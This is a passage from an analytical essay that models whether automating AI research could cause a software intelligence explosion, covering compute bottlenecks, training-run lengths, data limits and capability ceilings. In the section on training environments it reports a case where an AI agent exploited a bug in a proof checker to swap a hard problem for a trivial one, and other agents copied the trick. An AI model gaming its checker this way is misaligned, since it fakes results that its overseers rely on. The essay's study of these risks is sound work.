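The strongest reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm trains a model of a given ability with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Experimental compute is then effectively KA, and labour also grows in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs to the production function doubles R, so research input rises in proportion to A whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling disappears, and the condition for a blow-up is again r > 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues this on historical grounds, since past algorithmic improvements made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

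The reply fails if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the best available. Efficiency gains then improve the experiments and the best model by the same factor, so the number of experiments relative to the best model stays where it was. In Whitfill and Wu's notation that number is

x × (research compute)/(training compute)

where x measures how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, x is 1,000. With chips fixed, and the same division of chips between research and training, only a rising x can increase the number of useful experiments.

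Forethought objects that frontier experiments can't be essential, because the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that compute for the largest training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, while the stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of full-size experiments that all the world's chips could run falls by roughly a quarter each year, yet software progress has not visibly slowed. This is strong evidence against σ = 0, because if σ were 0, more researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers was also growing and the leading companies may have increased their share of the world's chips.

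Whether small experiments are enough is partly an empirical question about algorithms. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes research at the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the improvements that help most at large scale are also the ones that need the most compute to find and confirm. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

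C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise C only until A reaches 100. After that C stays at 10,000, and even explosive growth in A would have no effect on what the models can do.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why the bias towards large models may not be permanent. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that work well with a lot of it. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that improve small training runs, as many academic groups already do. This seems right, but it doesn't guarantee an unlimited supply of such algorithms.

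*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examines 312 runs in which AI agents did research with a limited compute budget. When the same agent worked on the same model, runs that used more of the budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still carried out all 40 of their experiments, using methods that needed less compute. This pattern is consistent with small experiments being less useful. But an agent whose search is going well may choose to use more compute, so the correlation doesn't show that more compute causes better results.

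The last reply is that better researchers choose better experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its AI systems' research decisions with those of human researchers, and that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. *TasteVal* (2026) isolates this skill by giving an AI system 40 hours on a single chip to decide which experiments to run, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. Because compute is fixed, a higher score has to come mostly from better choices.

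Choosing experiments better can raise the limit on research speed a long way, but probably not indefinitely. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, perfect judgement would make research at most twenty times as productive, unless the improvements also became larger. Current agents are far from that point. In a 2026 test by METR, an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It quickly found cheap gains, but they levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while returns to spending on human researchers held up much better. That money covered the agent's experiments, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain why it stalled. This was a single run, but it suggests that finding good ideas is still a bottleneck.

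AI labour and experiments use the same chips, so how companies divide those chips shows how they value one against the other. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been 1 percent or less at the start, but we can't infer its current size from the growth alone. The growth does show that OpenAI moved chips to AI labour from other uses as that labour improved, which is what we would expect if extra labour still had a high return.

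### Power and chips

All of this assumes a fixed stock of compute. The stock is actually growing, but chip factories and power stations limit how fast it grows. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn such limits into a proof that AI capability can't become infinite. They are right that a data centre can only do so many operations per second, because its power supply has a maximum and any computation uses some energy.

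The proof fails after that point. Jafari and colleagues measure capability by how far a model's error has fallen towards a floor that no model can beat. Since the error can't go below the floor, capability has a maximum by definition, with or without limits on power. They also propose to detect a coming blow-up by estimating the exponent p in the equation dI/dt = aI^p, where I is capability. They claim that moving the zero point of the scale doesn't change their conclusions. But if I grows exponentially, p is 1, and adding 1 to every value of I changes the estimate to 2 at the moment when the new value is 2, so ordinary exponential growth would look like the start of a blow-up.

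Even a sound limit on compute would not on its own rule out a blow-up in software, because the argument for a software explosion already assumes that compute is fixed. A power limit matters only if researchers can't get unlimited progress out of a limited number of operations, for instance because labour and compute are complements. In that case the growth of compute determines the pace. Once labour is abundant, R grows at the same rate as K, and software efficiency grows exponentially at r times that rate, with no critical time. This calculation takes the growth of compute as given, but if better AI also sped up the supply of chips, the economic loops could still produce a blow-up.

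Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute has recently grown 3.75-fold a year, with compute per dollar rising 1.5-fold and spending 2.5-fold. With r = 1.2, software efficiency would grow almost 5-fold a year. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year and software efficiency only 1.6-fold.

Spending can't keep rising as fast as it has, since another five years at 2.5-fold a year would multiply it almost a hundredfold. Local opposition is also slowing construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that this opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects cancelled over the past three years were worth 85 billion dollars.

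## Waiting time and data as limits

Even with all the chips and power it wanted, a company would have to finish training a new AI model before that model could help design the next one. The growth equations so far leave out this delay, since every software gain in them speeds up research immediately. In Ord's model, self-improvement happens in steps, and a blow-up is much harder to reach.

### Growth in steps

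Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so the sound gets louder each time it goes round the loop. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long. In AI self-improvement, a step can last months or years.

Let A_n be the capability of an AI system after n steps. Each step adds an amount that depends on the current level:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

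The generation time, T_n, is the time that step n takes. (Demographers use the same term for the average age of parents when their children are born.) If every step takes six months, only ten steps fit into five years. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite after five years however fast f grows. The same is true if the steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

If a system's capability A grows at 20 percent a year at first, with a growth rate proportional to A, then under continuous feedback it follows dA/dt = 0.2A² and reaches infinity after five years. The table compares this with a system whose gains arrive only at the end of each six-month step, so that A_(n+1) = A_n + 0.1A_n².

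| Year | Continuous feedback | Six-month steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 5 | Infinite | 6.1 |
| 6.5 | | 58 |
| 7.5 | | 16,000 |
| 8.5 | | 7 × 10¹³ |

In the stepped version, no singularity occurs in year 5, but growth is still enormous a few years later. Once A is large, each step roughly squares it, much as in the equation dx/dt = x log x. Among continuous equations, only a narrow band between exponential and hyperbolic growth behaves like this, but Ord shows that accelerating growth normally does so when the steps have a fixed length.

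### Steps that add up to a date

A blow-up needs infinitely many steps before the critical time, so the generation times must have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. As with doubling times, shrinking towards zero is not enough to meet it. Generation times that halve at every step have a finite sum, but generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … years do not. Ord adds a boundlessness condition, that A would pass every finite level if the steps went on for ever.

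He proves that A blows up if and only if both conditions hold. If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many steps happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. If the boundlessness condition fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many steps.

In Ord's simplified form of Solomonoff's model, each doubling of chip speed halves the time the artificial researchers need for the next doubling, so the Zeno condition holds. Moravec later found that the chips don't have to improve exponentially. The condition still holds if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

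How much each step adds hardly matters. Adding 1 every time is enough, and so is adding 1/n at step n, since that sum has no limit. On the other hand, no gain per step is large enough to make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord shows this with a pair of loops:

| | Multiplying loop | Adding loop |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of step n | Multiplies A by 2^A | Adds 1/n to A |
| Length of step n, in years | 1/n | 1/n^1.01 |
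| Blow-up? | No | Yes |

Starting from 1, the multiplying loop takes A to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 2.1 years, yet A remains finite on every date. The steps of the adding loop take 100.6 years in total, so A becomes infinite at that time. But if A starts at 0, it has reached only about 460 one year earlier. The multiplying loop is therefore far ahead for almost the whole century, and a forecaster who asks only whether a blow-up will happen would wrongly pick the adding loop as the more dramatic one.

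A doubling time that falls towards zero doesn't always lead to a blow-up, because generation times may not shrink with it. Suppose A starts at 2 and squares itself in every six-month step. The first step contains one doubling, the next contains two of three months each, and the one after that contains four of six weeks each. The number of doublings in a step rises as fast as their length falls, so every step still takes six months and A stays finite. Doubling times such as METR's can therefore be used to detect faster-than-exponential growth, but generation times are needed to tell whether that growth leads to a blow-up.

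### What sets the shortest step

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as finding a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on chips. Improving pretraining takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

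Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes a fast loop in which 18 AI models made 153 attempts to speed up the training of a small language model. The best attempt, by Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record in just under nine days. By the published scores, it had closed about 40 percent after one day, so the other eight days added about as much as the first. The agent itself did not improve, since its research produced a better recipe for training a different, smaller model.

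Other waits come from the physical world. An advanced chip spends months in the factory. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems may think of new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but confirming them takes as long as the chemical reactions involved. Simulation can replace some experiments, but not for new organisms or long-term weather. Some waits are deliberate, such as safety tests that a regulator requires before release, but these delay the research loop only if they also apply to the company's own use of the model.

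Modellers discuss training runs more than any other wait. According to Epoch AI, training took 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020, 95 for GPT-4, 89 for Llama 3.1 and 90 for Grok 3 in 2025. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4, so developers had used their extra chips to train a larger model rather than to shorten the run. Epoch AI estimates that training time, which is part of the generation time, has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 for the largest language models.

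There is an economic reason why it should not do so for ever. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a critique of an earlier Epoch model, sets out the reasoning. Suppose that efficiency improves at a rate g and a team has a deadline T years away. If the team waits s years before it starts, it can use better methods but has less time, so its effective compute is proportional to

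e^(gs) (T − s)

This is largest when T − s, the length of the run, equals 1/g. If only hardware improves, g is 0.281 a year and the best length is 42.6 months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times, g is 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch expects training runs to reach that length in about May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

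By the same formula, if AI doubled software efficiency every month, the best length for a training run would be about six weeks. Faster progress therefore favors shorter runs, which helps a blow-up continue until something other than economics stops runs from getting shorter.

### Retraining

Tom Davidson's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) starts from an estimate that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. In the hyperbolic equation, the growth rate is proportional to A^ε, so five doublings correspond to ε = 1/5.

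To run the whole cycle twice as fast, developers also have to halve the training time. They can use one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model on half the compute, instead of a better model on the same compute. Doubling the pace then takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so ε falls to 1/6 and the critical time, 1/(εg₀), rises by 20 percent, from 5/g₀ to 6/g₀. The delay is greater in more explosive cases. If the pace would otherwise double after one software doubling, retraining raises this to two and doubles the critical time.

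Davidson also simulated AI suddenly taking over the research, before developers have shortened their runs. At first, software efficiency doubles roughly every month, about ten times the pace of 2025. The table gives the number of months until the equations reach infinity.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
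| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long, but every entry is still finite. This is because Davidson lets training runs become arbitrarily short, so his model satisfies the Zeno condition by assumption. He warns that the slowdown could be much larger if developers can't spread training over enough chips at once.

A minimum training time matters more in more explosive cases. To cut a run from 100 days to one, the pace must increase 100-fold. If each doubling of pace requires six doublings of software efficiency, efficiency must rise by a factor of 100⁶, or a trillion, and it would probably reach some ceiling first. If each requires only two, a factor of 100², or 10,000, is enough. A higher minimum takes effect sooner. If no run can be shorter than a month, the six-doubling case reaches the minimum after efficiency rises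 about 1,400-fold.

Developers can also improve a model without training it from scratch. Davidson's examples include better prompts, better tools, fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on less compute. In their Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson also conclude that workarounds could allow a runaway loop even though training takes months.

Evidence from recent models partly supports this. The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tested models on daily news to find where their knowledge ends, and estimates that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards all come from one pretraining run. Anthropic has not confirmed this. On a measure OpenAI has published of how well its models predict text after pretraining, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Zvi Mowshowitz infers from this in *OpenAI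 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training.

Those later stages also take time. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. Skipping a new pretraining run therefore shortens the generation time but does not bring it near zero.

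Developers could shorten pretraining itself by making it more efficient. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company Magic claims to have matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. On the same chips, that would shorten a 90-day run to about two days. Magic then trained a better model with ten times as much compute, so it too used much of the gain to improve capability.

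### From a blow-up to a fast exponential

Ord thinks a floor on the generation time is a particularly likely cutoff, and describes four phases of growth that would result. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth accelerates. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

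Suppose that each generation doubles A, that the first takes a year, and that each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before. The generation times add up to ten years, so A becomes infinite in year 10. The table shows what happens if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum.

| Shortest generation time | Acceleration ends in year | Growth after that | A in year 10 (start = 1) |
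|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.2 | 4-fold a year | 65,536 |
| 3 months | 7.7 | 16-fold a year | 8.4 million |
| 1 month | 9.2 | 4,096-fold a year | 8.6 billion |

The cutoff turns the blow-up into rapid exponential growth. Nothing special happens in year 10 in any of these cases, and with a floor of six months the acceleration ends almost five years earlier. An observer in year 4 would see the same growth in all three.

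Once the generation time reaches its floor, A grows exponentially only if each generation improves it by the same factor. If each generation added a fixed amount instead, A would grow linearly. If each generation improved A by a larger factor than the last, A would grow faster than exponentially, but still without a critical time.

### What a generation can learn from

Shorter steps don't help if successive systems stop getting better, which could happen if they run out of data. Genewein and colleagues say models are growing faster than the supply of new human-written text that improves them in pretraining. They cite one forecast of a shortage within this decade. Training each model on the unfiltered output of the last is a poor substitute for new text, because in experiments performance levelled off or even degraded.

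The results are better when something can separate good output from bad. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. These attempts are the new data, so more compute produces more data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way by playing against itself, because the rules of a game determine who has won. Self-play can still be slow. In Epoch's data, AlphaZero trained for one day, while OpenAI Five, which learned a complex video game, trained for 296 days.

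The recent feats that Genewein and colleagues list come mostly from fields with such checks. They include the Navier–Stokes proof and other mathematics that a computer can verify, the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. It is unclear how much synthetic data contributed to these feats, because the models also had better pretraining and more compute. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear how far generated data can replace human text in pretraining, but they think a shortage of data could slow progress without stopping it.

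Each kind of task also needs a training environment, which consists of a setting where the model can act and a checker that scores the result. The rules of chess provide both with little extra work. For software, somebody has to write tests that reject wrong programs. For running a company, the result of a decision may come years later and depend on much else. AI systems can help build environments, which would reduce the work, but a model trained with a flawed checker learns the wrong thing. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents was trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, although some agents objected.

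Ord sees a limit in tasks that lack a reliable checker, and another in knowledge that people can't put into words or that depends on a particular context, because training data mostly lack it. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained on as much text as modern models, but all of it from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. Nobody has run this experiment at full scale, so their doubt is only a judgement. If they are right, AI systems would need to gather new observations themselves, and progress would slow to the pace of experiments.

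A shortage of data may limit the breadth of an intelligence explosion more than its speed, because the AI research loop needs only narrow capabilities to accelerate. Much of AI research can be checked by measuring, for example, whether a new training method lowers a model's error.

### Why measurements can't settle it

Ord cautions that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude a blow-up. The same is true of growth in steps, because both of his conditions concern the whole infinite series. After 100 steps, a generation time of 1/n and one of 1/n^1.01 differ by less than 5 percent, but only the second allows a singularity. Ord treats returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below it as limited evidence against one. He also suggests looking at how the returns are changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

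OpenAI's pretraining figures show how hard it is to interpret a real acceleration. The company measured how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

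This is evidence that gains from pretraining have not stalled, at least for code. It could be the start of Ord's accelerating phase, or the one-time effect of a few better training recipes. According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample is small, as OpenAI admits. Even if the acceleration is real, two slopes aren't enough to distinguish a hyperbola from a move to a faster exponential.

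Ord proposes that governments consider requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for training with verifiable rewards. If those times stopped falling while capability still grew quickly, outsiders could see that the loop had reached its minimum generation time.

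## How much of the explosion is left after the cutoff

Compute limits, generation times and data shortages can each end hyperbolic growth in AI before the critical time. How much of the predicted explosion still happens depends on how far growth has gone by the cutoff and how fast it is at that point.

### Growth up to a ceiling

Let A be software efficiency, equal to 1 at the start, and suppose that it grows hyperbolically until it hits a ceiling at X. By the earlier formula for the time needed to reach a given size, it gets there at

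t_X = t_c(1 − X^(−ε))

The growth rate is proportional to A^ε, so at the ceiling it is X^ε times its initial value. The table assumes that software efficiency initially triples each year, so t_c = 1/(1.10ε). Each cell gives the time to reach the ceiling, then the factor by which the growth rate has increased by then.

| Gain at the ceiling | ε = 0 (exponential) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
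| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years, 1 | 4.5 years, 2 | 21 months, 32 | 11 months, 1,000 |
| 100,000-fold | 10.5 years, 1 | 6.2 years, 3.2 | 22 months, 316 | 11 months, 100,000 |
| Trillion-fold | 25 years, 1 | 8.5 years, 16 | 22 months, 1 million | 11 months, 1 trillion |

With ε = 0.1, a thousandfold gain arrives less than two years earlier than under plain exponential growth, and the growth rate has only doubled by then. With ε = 1, the same gain takes 11 months, and software is doubling every five and a half hours by the end. No training run is that short, so the generation time would stop the acceleration long before A reached the ceiling.

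With ε = 1, the distance to the ceiling hardly changes the date when the software reaches it, because nearly all the growth happens in the last days. With ε = 0.1, the distance determines whether growth ever becomes dramatic. Software with a thousandfold ceiling improves threefold in its first year of growth and about sevenfold in its last. With a trillion-fold ceiling, it improves about 24,000-fold in its last year.

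A real ceiling would probably slow growth before A reached it. Adding the brake from the earlier example gives

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)(1 − A/K)

The growth rate now peaks when A is ε/(1 + ε) times the ceiling K. With ε = 1 and K = 1,000, as in that example, the peak is 250 times the initial rate instead of 1,000 times. A small ε leaves very little of the explosion under this kind of ceiling. With ε = 0.1 and the same K, the growth rate peaks when A is only 91, at just 43 percent above its initial value. Software that starts out improving threefold a year would reach a peak of not quite fivefold a year, then improve more and more slowly as A approaches the ceiling.

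### How far away the ceiling is

Ord describes several possible ceilings at very different heights. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Resources set a lower limit, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Lower still, the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm. Progress could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that started the process. Explosions could therefore end at different levels, and need not reach perfect rationality.

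The human brain is the usual yardstick for how efficient software could become. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite a rough estimate that large language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person's brain uses by adulthood. They think the true limit on efficiency lies far beyond the brain. The comparison leaves out the computation that evolution, in effect, used to design the brain, so it may exaggerate how much a better learning algorithm could gain.

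GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, released four years earlier. Effective training compute counts both chips and better algorithms. GPT-2 wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about science and law. So if the ceiling is at the brain's efficiency, better software alone could produce about one more jump of that size. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that a software feedback loop could raise algorithmic efficiency a billion-fold within ten years, compared with a thousandfold without one.

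### What the simulations find

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran the research equation many times with different values for the returns to research, the speed-up when AI takes over the work, and the distance to the ceiling. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten years into that time.

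The truncation formula helps to explain the difference. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain. Davidson's simulations of retraining started with software doubling about once a month. At that pace a thousandfold gain takes ten months even if growth never accelerates, so the initial jump in speed is enough to fit three years of progress into one. Fitting ten years of progress, a ten-billion-fold gain, into one year from the same start requires an ε of at least about 0.11 and a ceiling more than ten billion times the starting level.

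The ceiling is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden estimated it by interviewing people about how software might improve beyond the brain's efficiency, then asking reviewers to check the results. When readers criticised the paper for false precision, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty is "way bigger" than the simulations allow. A wider range would make both very large and small explosions more likely.

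AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead tracks research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. It defines superintelligence as a system that leads the best human experts by twice as much as they lead the median professional, on virtually all cognitive tasks. Once AI has overtaken the best human researchers, simulated runs range from reaching superintelligence within months to fizzling out until developers add more compute. A fast run usually needs each doubling of capability to take less time than the last, and in the fastest runs better taste alone is enough to make this happen. Growth then levels off at the limits of intelligence, the assumption that Ord criticises.

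In the model, the chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year is 26 percent. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, puts that chance at 30 percent in his own forecast, and raises the chance of taking under three years from 43 to 60 percent. His main reason is that the model leaves out the automation of chip design and chip factories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also helped build it, trusts the model's dates more than its takeoff speeds. About three months later, AI Futures Project moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, but an earlier start does not imply a larger explosion.

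In a third model, a finite frontier always ends the runaway. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures capability x on a scale where 0 is today and 1 is the furthest that present methods can go. He places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Research becomes harder as x approaches 1, while better AI makes research more productive. The ratio of these two effects is

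R = aχ(1 − x)/2

where a measures how strongly a gain in capability raises research productivity, and χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system. Progress speeds up while R is above 1 and slows down when R is below 1. Since the factor 1 − x falls to zero at the frontier, R must eventually drop below 1 however large a is.

| Strength of feedback a | Progress starts to slow at x = | Years from human-level AI to superintelligence |
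|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.45 |

With a = 3, the acceleration ends before AI reaches human level, but reaching superintelligence still takes a sixth as long as it does without feedback, because the productivity gains remain after the acceleration ends. Near the superintelligence threshold, research is slowing down but still runs about nine times as fast as it would without feedback.

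Burtsev chose the thresholds and feedback strengths for illustration, so the years in the table are not forecasts. He set the pace without feedback so that human-level AI arrives in 2050, in line with surveys of experts. He notes that a new research paradigm would move the frontier outwards and could start another runaway. AI progress would then resemble Hanson's phases of world output more than a single hyperbola.

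### Chips after software

The supply of AI labour can keep growing after software efficiency A reaches a ceiling, because that supply is the product CA and still rises with compute C. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a software feedback loop from two that increase compute. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories. Either could keep AI progress going if a software explosion stalled or never started.

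If software has stopped improving, chips improve 1.5-fold a year, and feedback gives ε = 0.5, the truncation formula gives a thousandfold gain after 4.8 years, compared with 17 years without feedback. But if each generation of chips takes two years, only two generations fit into 4.8 years, and each would have to improve chips more than 30-fold. Feedback in hardware can shorten the 17 years, but probably not to anywhere near 4.8.

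The production loop is slower still at first, because someone has to build the factories and the machines that go into them. In the past, more machines didn't lead to explosive growth because people had to operate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that robots able to do nearly all manual work would remove that limit. An economy could then build its own mines, factories and power plants, and double again and again. They compare today's general-purpose robots to "an extremely drunk person", but expect better AI to improve them and mass production to make them cheaper, as it did with solar panels. The panels' price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, an average price drop of about 27 percent for each doubling of capacity.

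This loop also has a physical limit. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 170 million gigawatts, and AI chips use a few tens of gigawatts, so solar power on Earth could run at most a few million times as many chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. Most of that growth would have to come from better chips and software, or from industry in space.

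Compute can also fall behind software. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI, and the available compute grows by 28 percent a year. If the compute available when human-level AI arrives is twice what that AI needs, it takes 15.6 years to grow to what superintelligence needs, although the software would be ready in 11.8 years. His growth rate is very low, however. At the recent rate of 3.75-fold a year, compute would reach that level in three years.

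The political effects depend on which loop drives the growth. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because it needs little beyond the chips that company or country already has. An explosion that includes chip production would involve suppliers and builders in many countries. It would start more gradually, giving other countries more time to react, but could still become very fast.

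### A very high level

The extreme outcome people associate with a singularity may be very high capability, very fast progress, or a break with the past that institutions cannot keep up with. Each can happen without the others, and a cutoff affects each differently.

The level AI reaches depends mainly on the ceiling. If the ceiling allowed it, software that improved threefold a year, with no feedback, would be about a trillion times better after 25 years. So if growth does not accelerate, AI could still reach a very high level, but it would take longer.

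The philosopher David Thorstad doubts both the acceleration and the level. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Summary* condenses, he argues that sustained accelerating growth in machine intelligence is a strong claim, and that its defenders have not supplied the very strong evidence it needs. Research usually becomes less productive over time. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. One slow component can also hold back a whole system, and chips are running into physical limits on size and heat.

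Thorstad's remaining argument is that large growth in hardware can bring much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors in a circuit rose 33-million-fold in about fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement.

Ord's point about scales is that if A becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. This helps only if A really does become infinite. If a ceiling cuts off the growth, the choice of scale matters a great deal. Suppose capability rises by one step for each tenfold gain in efficiency. A thousandfold gain then adds three steps, and a trillion-fold gain adds twelve. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are five or six steps apart, so a truncated explosion could add between about half and about twice that leap, and nobody knows what two such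 leaps beyond the best human researchers would look like.

Readers of the post replied that diminishing returns do not rule out acceleration, because AI research effort could grow faster than research gets harder. This is the case where r is above 1 in the models, and the evidence on r is inconclusive. They also replied that the argument need not depend on intelligence, because if AI does thousands of times as much intellectual work as all human researchers, the consequences could be enormous even if no single system is much cleverer than a person. This second reply is weaker where, as with Vinge's dog, quantity can't make up for a missing ability.

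### A very fast pace

Ord argues that a tenfold speed-up is dangerous even if the growth curve keeps its shape. If capability would follow A(t) with human researchers alone, and AI turns this into A(10t), each year brings a decade of progress. He worries that AI capabilities would then outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. Each new model would be a larger jump, with fewer chances to learn from the failures of models in between. A company six months ahead of its rival would have a lead of five years at the old pace, which favours a winner-take-all race.

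A large, rapid gain doesn't require an equation with a critical time. In the hyperbolic equation, A has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/ε) before feedback alone makes growth ten times as fast. That factor is ten for ε = 1 but ten billion for ε = 0.1, and a ceiling may well prevent a rise that large. A single jump in speed doesn't require A to rise first. If automation makes research ten times as fast overnight and growth is exponential from then on, a thousandfold gain takes seven and a half months, compared with 11 months for ε = 1 without the jump.

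Ord's tenfold speed-up in research and a blow-up in growth both depend on ρ, which is uncertain, but the speed-up is possible at some values of ρ that rule out the blow-up. Suppose labour and compute have equal weights and λ is 0.6. If they are strong complements, with ρ at −0.4, even unlimited AI labour makes research less than three times as fast. At ρ = −0.1, the limit is 64 times.

Thorstad accepts that AI could advance a great deal in a short time, but denies that this would be a singularity. One commenter on the post compares a brief period of accelerating growth to the growth of the world's population between 1800 and 2000, which they call impressive but not like crossing the horizon of a black hole. Another objects that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents, and that a few days of rapid growth might be enough for this. If so, the singularity claim depends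 on AI crossing that threshold, and the shape of the growth curve only affects how much warning people get. The claim would then also need separate evidence that AI systems above the threshold would take control from people, because a growth equation can't show this.

### A break that institutions cannot follow

To argue that an explosion can be disruptive without reaching infinity, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, the course they chose would have been "quite different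 and filled with far more risks".

The acceleration is dangerous because some things, such as human thought, elections and court cases, don't speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing the same century of inventions arriving at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

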